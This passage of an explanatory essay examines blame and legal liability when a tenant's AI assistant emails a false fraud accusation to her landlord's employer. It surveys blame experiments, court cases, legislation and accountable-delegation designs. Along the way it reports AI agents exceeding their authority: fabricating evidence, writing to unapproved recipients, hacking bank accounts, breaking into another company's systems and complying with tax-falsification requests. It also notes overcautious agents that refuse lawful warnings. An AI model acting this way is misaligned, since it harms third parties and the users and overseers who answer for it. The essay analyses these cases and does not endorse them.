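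*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports experiments closer to the tenant's case, since the AI commits a crime rather than failing at a puzzle. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user who wanted money for a political campaign. The researchers varied what the user had said, and participants rated his blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100.

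| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Asked it to "generate money quickly" | 50 | 74 |
| Only told it about his plans and his need for funds | 49 | 73 |

Together with the die-roll results, these ratings suggest that vague orders appeal to someone with bad intentions because they make it easier to ask for wrongdoing and reduce the blame afterwards. But the experiment does not show that participants were wrong to blame the second user less. The story says this user never asked for a crime, and a person who did not intend a crime usually deserves less blame than one who ordered it. The third user's rating is more puzzling because he asked for nothing, yet participants blamed him as much as the man who set the AI its goal.

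When the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had made the vague request fell from 50 to 28. This drop is harder to defend, because he had done the same thing in both versions. Adding the developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, but participants seem to have treated blame as something to share out, with less left for the user each time another name was added. A lawyer could exploit this by describing the tenant's assistant as a model, a search tool, an email function and a set of standing instructions.

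### Where the AI's share goes

Blaming an AI causes a practical problem because the AI cannot pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, such as one in which an AI system deleted a firm's data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

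Among the participants who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. How human-like they considered AI systems had little to do with it. Three participants who judged the same case, about a leaked manuscript, began with identical figures and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
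| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the deployer's, although the facts had not changed.

In 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had assigned fault to the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. This figure overstates the problem, because the shares had to add up to 100% and raising the remaining shares proportionally is a reasonable way to achieve that. The victim or user received more than a proportional increase would have given them in 26 of the 95 judgments (27%) where the comparison was possible. Even some of these may reflect people changing their minds, since no comparison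 group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

If people reasoned this way about the deposit, they could blame the landlord for the agent's conduct. A juror who first blamed the agent might decide, once that was no longer an option, that the landlord had brought the email on himself by ignoring two reminders.

Nguyen and colleagues also taught the participants how fault translates into money. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if he is even slightly at fault. After learning the rule, few changed their judgment of a party's fault enough to cross the threshold. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument about the facts and did not mention the rule or the money.

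### Easier on oneself than on others

Self-interest can also affect how people assign blame. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 1,259 people in three studies to judge wrongs that involved both a person and an AI. In the first study, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving car to an "Assertive" mode and that it had hit a pedestrian. They were slightly more lenient towards themselves than towards Alex, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. They also attributed more agency to the car when they imagined owning it.

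The second study concerned someone who kept $8 out of $10 after consulting an AI adviser called Delphi. Participants rated the conduct from −50 (worst) to 50 (best). If Delphi had called the division ethical, they gave themselves −12 and another person −21. If Delphi had called it unethical, they rated themselves more harshly, at −18 compared with −13 for another person. So people excuse themselves only when the AI's involvement gives them a justification.

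In the third study, participants judged a man or a woman who had made the same selfish division. They were more lenient towards a person of their own gender when Delphi had approved the choice, but not when the person had decided alone. Similarly, someone who has delegated correspondence to an assistant may find it easier to excuse the tenant than a landlord would.

Dong and Bocian acknowledge that their participants had not really done anything wrong and had no money at stake. They also did not include a human adviser, so a trusted friend's approval might have had the same effect as Delphi's.

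### Clashing results

People sometimes blame machines more than humans and sometimes less. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared control and both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. *Road rage against the machine* describes recent research in which people tend to blame intelligent machines more than people for identical harm. In the bank story, participants blamed the human more. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a man decided to hack the bank, participants gave him 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had done the same.

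Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning systems for drivers that did and did not use AI. Participants regarded both kinds as mere tools, but they divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when the system used AI. Describing a product as AI may therefore affect how people judge its user, whatever the product does.

Some of the disagreement arises because participants knew different things. In the bank story, they knew that the AI had chosen the crime. In the lending-team experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, where the human was judged more harshly, nobody knew who had made the mistake. This suggests that people blame the human when the facts are unclear, which is how someone ends up in a moral crumple zone. If so, how much people blame the tenant would depend heavily on the log. The building firm, which had only her name and an accusation, would tend to blame her, while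 a jury that had seen in the log that the agent searched for the employer by itself might excuse her too readily.

People's views on who is to blame can also differ from their views on who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. Someone who blames the tenant may still think a company should compensate the landlord.

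### Noticing the errors in a real case

None of these studies can establish how much blame a user deserves. If most people blame her less because a machine did the work, she may really have had less control, or the machine may have distracted them from what she did. To tell which, we have to ask whether the detail that changed their minds is morally relevant. For example, the user's intentions are relevant, but it doesn't matter morally whether a story describes her software as one part or two.

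A judge can look for signs that a vague request concealed a dishonest one. The user may have said she didn't mind how the agent succeeded, or turned down an honest setting for one that promised better results. She may also have kept using an agent after it cheated for her, or chosen one because it cheats. The tenant's request and settings show none of this, but the judge should still read her earlier conversations with the assistant, because a hint of dishonesty there would change the meaning of "Please get it back for me".

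Errors in the judge's own reasoning are harder to see from the inside, but some comparisons can reveal them:

- Replace the agent with a human assistant who was equally reliable and had the same instructions. If the tenant now seems much more or much less to blame for delegating, the judge should be able to name a relevant difference, such as the human's ability to refuse.
- Describe the assistant first as a single product and then as a model with several tools. Her blame should stay the same.
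- Write down the landlord's share of the fault before ruling out the agent as a party. If his share rises afterwards by more than the arithmetic requires, somebody should point to the fact that justifies it.
- Imagine the landlord as the one who used the assistant and the tenant as the one it accused. A judge whose verdict follows the person and not the conduct is taking sides.
- Check when each argument first appeared. A new view of the facts deserves suspicion if it came up only after the judge learned who would have to pay.

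## What courts and legislatures have decided

The law sometimes makes a person pay damages even though nobody blames her. The landlord's most natural claim is defamation, because the agent sent his employer a false and damaging statement about him, but it is less obvious whom he should sue. In August 2026, a US appeals court remarked that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on ascribing responsibility for AI agents, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. Judges therefore have to work mostly from older rules.

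### Liability with and without fault

Under the law of negligence, a person must pay for harm she caused by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken. One test of whether a rule tracks blame is whether a defendant can escape liability by proving she was careful, and in negligence she can.

US defamation law usually works this way too, at least when the victim is a private person. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law that judges often follow, someone publishes a statement if she communicates it to a third party intentionally or "by a negligent act". The tenant could therefore be liable for an email she never meant to send, if leaving the agent unsupervised was negligent.

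Under strict liability, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for its neighbour's cracked walls, however carefully it worked. One reason is that the firm profits from the blasting and the neighbour does not. Another is that the firm decides how much blasting to do, and will do less if it has to pay for the damage. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) applies the first reason to AI companies, arguing that strict liability would shift the risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

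In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI with activities like blasting, because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can remove. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI reportedly did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. In such a case there may be no customer to hold accountable, since the company that built the agent was also running it.

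Even if courts accepted Porcaro's argument, it would do little for the landlord, because the traditional US rule for ultrahazardous activities covers physical harm, and he has lost income and reputation.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer, for example, pays for harm that an employee does on the job, even if the employer was careful. The rule puts the cost on someone who can usually afford it and can change how the work is done. But it requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and in law only a person can do that.

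### Why the law of agency fits badly

Under the law of agency, an agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has said and done. He has apparent authority if her words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that he may act for her, even if she has privately told him not to. If he acts without either, the principal is not bound unless she later approves the act. The agent may then have to compensate the outsider for claiming authority he lacked.

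If the tenant had hired a human assistant, the assistant would have had actual authority to send the reminders but not to make a false accusation of fraud. He might still have had apparent authority, because the tenant had let him use her email account. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can be vicariously liable for defamation that her agent commits with apparent authority. The tenant might therefore have to pay for the assistant's lie, although most people would blame him for it. She could then try to recover the money from him.

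Software does not fit these rules. It cannot consent to act for anyone, which the law requires of an agent, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to reasonably believe that the tenant wanted something. Neither she nor the landlord could recover anything from it. A comment in the same Restatement therefore treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

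People are not automatically liable for everything their instruments do, although the comment seems to endorse the view that the user stays accountable. If a new car's brakes fail because the manufacturer fitted them badly, an injured pedestrian's claim is against the manufacturer, unless the driver had noticed something wrong.

A company can be a legal agent even if the software it supplies cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday for discrimination after its software screened his job applications to many employers. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. By analogy, the deployer could be the tenant's agent in the dispute over her deposit. The deployer would reply that it had agreed only to supply software, not to represent her.

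*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* starts instead from the "Downstream Principle", which holds that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, just as a catcher decides whether to catch a ball. Under this principle, the software that runs an agent is responsible for acting on the model's reply, since it could have rejected the reply. But by the same reasoning, the building firm that received the email would be responsible for believing the accusation. The firm may well have acted hastily in suspending the landlord, but defamation law still holds the publisher liable, because readers can be expected to believe a damaging statement and act on it.

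### Contracts, court filings and the autonomy defence

Contract law binds the user most firmly. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

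If the tenant's agent had offered to accept half the deposit and the landlord had agreed, the tenant would probably have been bound, although she never saw the offer. She might not be to blame for it, but the landlord could not have known what she had told her software, and she could have limited what it was allowed to offer. Under such rules, Sebastian Heyneman could not have escaped his agent's Davos sponsorship deal just by showing that he had been asleep, though Swiss law might have governed the deal.

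The 1999 Act assumes that a program can only follow its programming. A comment adds that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves it to the courts to adapt the definition.

A Singapore case shows where existing law will be difficult to adapt to AI agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to exchange one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known the contracts rested on a mistake. The programs could not know anything, so most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote B2C2's software. He had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and Quoine lost. That method works for a program whose prices somebody chose in advance, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent that negotiates with a landlord for a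 tenant, because nobody at the developer considered what the agent should offer.

Courts have been strict with lawyers who file citations that an AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the other side had questioned whether they were real. He also ordered them to write to the judges ChatGPT had named as authors of the false opinions. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

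This rule depends on whether the lawyer was at fault. Under federal procedure, a lawyer's signature certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer who had made one would have a defence. LoDuca, like the tenant, let unread text go out under his name. But he signed the filing himself and owed the court a professional duty, whereas the agent added the tenant's signature. A judge could expect her to take some care over her correspondence, but not to verify it as a lawyer would verify a filing.

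California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law applies equally to the tenant, the deployer and the developer.

But AB 316 does not make any of them liable. The landlord would still have to prove his claim, and each defendant could present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The tenant could not argue that she owes nothing because the agent wrote to the firm on its own, but she could argue that no reasonable user would have expected it to. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, and a jury may find it hard to separate them.

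### Amazon v. Perplexity

The clearest test of whether a user's permission passes to her AI agent is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon objected that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI and in breach of Amazon's terms, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar California law. It was clear that users had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts and that Amazon had refused it.

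In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports her finding that an AI agent's access to an account may be illegal if the website prohibits it, even when the account holder has agreed. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), stays during the appeal kept the injunction from taking effect.

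At the appeal hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's central finding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can "access" a computer under the 1986 law, and the judges concluded that the person here was the user. They were also reluctant to adopt Amazon's reading because it might expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

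The court therefore did not need to decide whether permission passes from a user to her agent. If the Assistant is only a tool, the user has entered her own account and no second person needs permission. This gives some legal support to the idea that a user who sends an agent is exercising her own rights. It also means that, under this law, the agent's actions on the website are the user's actions.

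The ruling depends heavily on how the software works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then carries out those instructions on Amazon's site, so Perplexity never communicates with Amazon directly. The judges contrasted this with the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. They left open the possibility that a company itself accesses a website if its agent has more autonomy or its servers contact the site directly.

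It is hard to see why this should matter morally. The tenant's deployer may well run her agent on its own servers, which would make the deployer look more like Power Ventures, but she would have typed the same request and seen just as little of what followed. The route the data takes matters for a law about entering computers, but it is a poor guide to who should answer for an accusation. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law.

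Perplexity's victory may leave its users more exposed to lawsuits. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue those users. He worries that people may accidentally incur serious liability if websites can enforce any restriction they like, but he also thinks a website needs some way to keep out visitors it has clearly refused.

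Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

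### Rules that look past the user

Companies have had less success arguing that their own AI is a separate party. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

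In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before a British Columbia small-claims tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

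The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it helps the tenant less than it first appears to. Moffatt was both the chatbot's user and the person it harmed. Air Canada deployed the chatbot, which spoke in the airline's name. In the deposit case, the deployer offered the assistant, but the email went out in the tenant's name. A lawyer for the landlord could therefore cite *Moffatt* against either the deployer or the tenant.

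The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user much more explicitly. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could take the controls while an authorised car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, she generally commits no driving offence. A government-approved company is responsible for how the car drives, and the regulator can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must take over when the car signals her to and gives her enough time. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

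This immunity is based on blame, since it spares a person from punishment for driving she did not control. Compensation works differently. Under a 2018 Act, when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while the manufacturer and the user argue. The tenant has no comparable protection, because no regulator tested her assistant before she was allowed to stop watching it, and there is no insurer to pay.

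In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after that date. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and cannot exclude this liability in its terms. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

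These rules would help someone who could not get the agent's log. But the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. Lost income or reputation is not enough by itself. The landlord could use the directive only if, for example, the accusation had caused an illness that a doctor could confirm.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where the victim must prove fault. If the victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output, which is the link the landlord would find hardest to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member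 of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach. Recent incidents involving agents have intensified the debate, including some during testing, before any customer had access.

In the United States, the most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule could protect the landlord, since he is a third party and nobody intended the accusation, but this depends on which harms and models the final text covers. The rule would place liability on the developer, not on the tenant or the deployer,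 even though the deployer wrote the instruction to keep following up.

The draft is not law. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Other proposals differ on who should be liable. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want users as well as makers to face civil and criminal liability when advanced models are misused (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

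### A jury divides the fault

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. McGee accepted that he had been careless. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

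In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its share, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

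The $43 million compensates the victims in proportion to Tesla's fault, while punitive damages punish conduct that a jury considers especially bad. The punitive damages made Tesla pay much more than a third of the victims' losses, even though it had the smaller share of the fault. Citing the percentages alone as evidence that the user is mainly responsible therefore leaves out most of what the jury decided.

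Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and McGee was supposed to keep watching the road. He would not have had the immunity that British law gives a user-in-charge, because it applies only if the government has authorised the car to drive itself. The tenant's position is between McGee's and a user-in-charge's. She was not ignoring a rule as McGee was, because the deployer offered her a setting in which she did not have to watch, but no public authority had decided that it was safe to stop watching.

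When several defendants share the fault, the rule for dividing compensation can matter as much as each one's percentage of the blame. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share, so if one has no money, the victim loses that share. In California, each defendant is liable for all of the victim's financial losses, such as wages, but only for its own share of harms such as distress. A Californian landlord could therefore collect all his lost wages from the deployer, even if a jury had put most of the fault on the tenant. The deployer would then have to try to recover the tenant's share from her, and would bear the loss if she could not pay.

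### What the landlord would have to prove

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia court. In May 2025, the judge ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that the company had warned users about errors, that the journalist had not believed the statement, and that Walters had not shown negligence or any loss.

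The landlord's case is stronger on several of these points. The firm received an ordinary email with no warning that an AI had written it, and believed it enough to suspend him. He would still find it hard to connect the accusation to a particular defendant.

| Defendant | Likely claim | What he would have to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Defamation | She was negligent in letting the agent send emails unread | An ordinary user would not have expected an accusation |
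| Deployer | Defamation or negligence | It should have tested the agent with people who don't reply, or screened its messages | The tenant sent the email, using the deployer's tool |
| Developer | Defamation or negligence | It knew or should have known how the model behaved, and failed to correct it or warn the deployer | The deployer's instruction to keep following up caused the email |

The table assumes US law. In England, a person who publishes a false and seriously harmful statement can be liable even if she honestly and reasonably believed it, so the main dispute would be over whether the tenant published the email.

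The deployer's defence is the one Perplexity used successfully against Amazon, but it is weaker here because negligence does not depend on who "accessed" anything. A company that supplies a tool must still take reasonable care over how the tool behaves, and in California it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

The landlord might sue all three and let the court decide each one's share of the liability. He would probably start with the tenant, whose name is on the email, and use the lawsuit to obtain the log. If she had to pay him, she could try to recover some of it from the companies, but the terms she accepted when she subscribed might make her responsible for whatever the assistant did on her behalf.

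## Setting the terms of delegation so that someone can answer

The landlord may have to sue the tenant just to find out why her assistant accused him of fraud. She and the deployer could have spared him the lawsuit by settling some terms before the assistant sent its first reminder.

Adam Schiavi, a bioethicist and intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital, proposes an arrangement he calls "authorized agency" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). An "authority envelope" limits what the agent may do. A publicly named "human-of-record" authorises those limits and answers for the agent. This person has "interrupt authority", the right to pause or disable the agent without being penalised at work. An "answerability chain" connects each of the agent's acts to the person who authorised it. Schiavi prefers this to making AI agents legal persons, which he fears would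 help people blame the bot for what they had set in motion.

Schiavi leaves most of the details open. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, supplies some of them in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow it, as Conventus Law points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In the tenant's case, most of this guidance would be for the deployer.

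### The scope of authority

Schiavi thinks permission to use email should specify the kinds of message, the recipients, the purposes, and the conditions under which the agent must stop or consult its owner. He doesn't think it is enough to say that the agent can use email, which is more or less what the tenant said. He wants the same detail about the data the agent may read and the money it may spend.

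A limit on recipients would have protected the landlord even if the agent had no moral judgment. If the email function had accepted only his address, the model could still have made up the forged bills, but the accusation would have gone to the one person who knew it was false. The deployer has to build such a limit into the software, because a sentence in the instructions is only more text for the model to process. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), similarly recommends restricting agents' access to tools and data and letting them use only approved services.

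The drawback is that the tenant must think about the dispute before she knows how it will go. If a letting agency turns out to be holding the deposit, an AI agent that may write only to the landlord cannot contact the agency until she changes the limits. Many people delegate to avoid this kind of work, so deployers would probably have to offer ready-made limits for common tasks.

An agent's limits can also widen without anyone noticing. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warns of this for agents that can change their goals or bring in other services and agents. Each step may look harmless. The tenant lets the agent write to the letting agency, then to anyone the agency mentions, and after a month it is writing to people she has never heard of. She or the deployer could detect this by comparing the recipients in the log with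 those in the original instruction. In a reply to a reader of *The Interposition Problem*, his post on a European Commission discussion site, Stefano Valente (2026) adds that an agent should need explicit approval each time it creates another agent. The new agent would have the user's authority without knowing what she intended.

Permission can also go out of date. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes authority that was valid when granted but is no longer valid when the agent uses it. If the landlord paid on Tuesday, a threatening letter on Wednesday would have no basis. The paper also discusses whether the person behind the agent can still redirect or stop it at that moment, which she may be unable to do if she is in hospital. An expiry date deals with part of this problem, but it also interrupts some tasks that are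 going well.

### Acts the user may not authorise

Some limits should hold whatever the user wants. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that designers should make AI agents refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would serve their principals. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent has his own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, a principal could profit from harm by having someone else do it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reaches a similar position from the duty of loyalty, arguing that an agent should put its user's interests first unless that would break the law.

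Such an agent would have helped most in the version of the case where the tenant wanted her landlord to suffer. It would also have refused the requests to falsify tax declarations that GPT-4 carried out in experiments by Köbis and colleagues. In the original case, though, the tenant ordered nothing unlawful, so the agent would have had to notice that its own plan was unlawful. Whether the plan was unlawful depended on whether the accusation was true, which the agent had not checked.

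*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests a more ambitious design, an agent that accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct. In theory, it would obey even without the threat of sanctions, which are hard to design for software, and it might respect the spirit of a law as well as its wording, but deployers should not rely on this yet. A more ordinary risk is that an agent trained to avoid illegality becomes overcautious and refuses to write a lawful warning of court action. A deployer can test whether the agent assists with unlawful requests or refuses lawful ones by giving it pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, such as whether the tenant has evidence.

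### A named person who can stop it

Schiavi insists that the human-of-record be an actual person, not "the system" or "the team". If the landlord has that person's name, he has someone to ask. A person who knows she will have to explain the agent's conduct also has a reason to check the agent's limits beforehand.

Schiavi wants this person to remain answerable even when the agent acts outside the limits she authorised. That is reasonable if she must explain what happened and help to put it right, but too strict if she is to blame for everything. The tenant authorised the agent's access to her email, so she seems to be the human-of-record under Schiavi's definition, but she did not know about the instruction to keep following up. If she were the only person named, she would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The deployer should therefore also name someone who answers for the settings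 that users cannot see or change, and who could meet the tracing condition of meaningful human control.

According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, an article by the law firm CMS, Singapore's guidance advises organisations to agree with outside parties such as model developers on who bears which risks, and to tie agents to a supervising human user or department that authorises what they do. A department still exists after an employee resigns, an advantage over Schiavi's scheme. But a department can more easily leave a complaint unanswered, because each member can assume that a colleague has dealt with it. Having a named head on duty would avoid most of this problem.

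People who are publicly named as responsible for an agent may receive threats if it makes an unpopular mistake. For private individuals, it may be enough for a platform to verify the name and disclose it to a person with a genuine complaint. A company has less excuse for anonymity, though it must pay for someone with the time and knowledge to answer for the agent.

The person named as accountable may also lack the power to stop the agent. For example, a compliance officer may have to apologise for what the agent does, yet need the sales director's consent to switch it off. The deployer can check whether she has real control by asking when she last paused the agent, how long that took and what happened to her afterwards. If she has never paused it, the deployer could hold a drill.

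### Records, and agents that give an account

Schiavi wants to be able to ask of any harmful act who authorised the scope, who could have prevented the act, and who must be responsible afterwards. Records can show who authorised the scope and help establish who could have prevented the act, but people have to judge who must be responsible. Mateescu expects users to be able to reconstruct what the agent did, on whose authority and for what purpose, but not to understand how the model works internally.

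A good record of the email to the firm would show the tenant's request, the deployer's standing instruction, the search result that named the employer, and any document that supported the claim of fraud. The last entry would have been empty, and a filter could have caught that before the email went out.

Outsiders need some of this information too. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for users to delegate authority so that others can verify whom an agent acts for and audit what it does. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* argues that this could work much as it does when a calendar app gets permission to read someone's calendar. The personnel office might then have learned that software wrote the email and that the tenant's permission did not extend to employers.

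Detailed records endanger privacy. The log of a deposit dispute may contain much of the tenant's inbox, including letters from people who never agreed to be logged. Records also fail if nobody can follow them, or if the only copy belongs to a company that would benefit from losing it. An auditor can test the records by picking an act at random and trying to trace it to an instruction. The record is inadequate if the trail ends at "the model decided".

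In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren want agents to do more than leave a trail. They ask how an agent could work out what account it owes, give it, and use the exchange to improve. They adopt a description of accountability in three phases:

- Information: the agent reports what it did.
- Debate: the other side asks questions, and the agent defends or explains its conduct.
- Judgment: the other side reaches a verdict and decides on any sanction.

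An agent built to answer for its actions would have to decide which records to keep before anyone complained. After the accusation, it could give the landlord the relevant entries and answer his questions at once, whereas the tenant would first have to find out what had happened. It could also point to mitigating circumstances, such as the instruction to keep following up.

It could do much less about the remedies. Cranefield and Oren list four, taken from work on public services: correcting the failure, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The deployer would have to pay the landlord's lost wages and change the standing instruction, and only the deployer could credibly promise that the same thing would not happen to the next landlord.

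Cranefield and Oren also distinguish two meanings of "account". It can mean a steward's figures, which an auditor can check against a standard, or a politician's story that excuses or justifies his conduct. Language models are very good at producing such stories, so the landlord should insist on an account that can be checked and treat the agent's story as a guide to the log, not a replacement for it.

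People who expect to justify themselves often become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren think rational agents designed to reason about accountability should avoid this, though systems may inherit it from human habits built into their design. Language models learn from human writing, so it is worth checking whether an agent that must explain every email stops sending useful ones. Cranefield and Oren offer only a research agenda and some initial solutions, so the tenant could not have chosen a ready-made agent of this kind.

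### Approval for acts that cannot be undone

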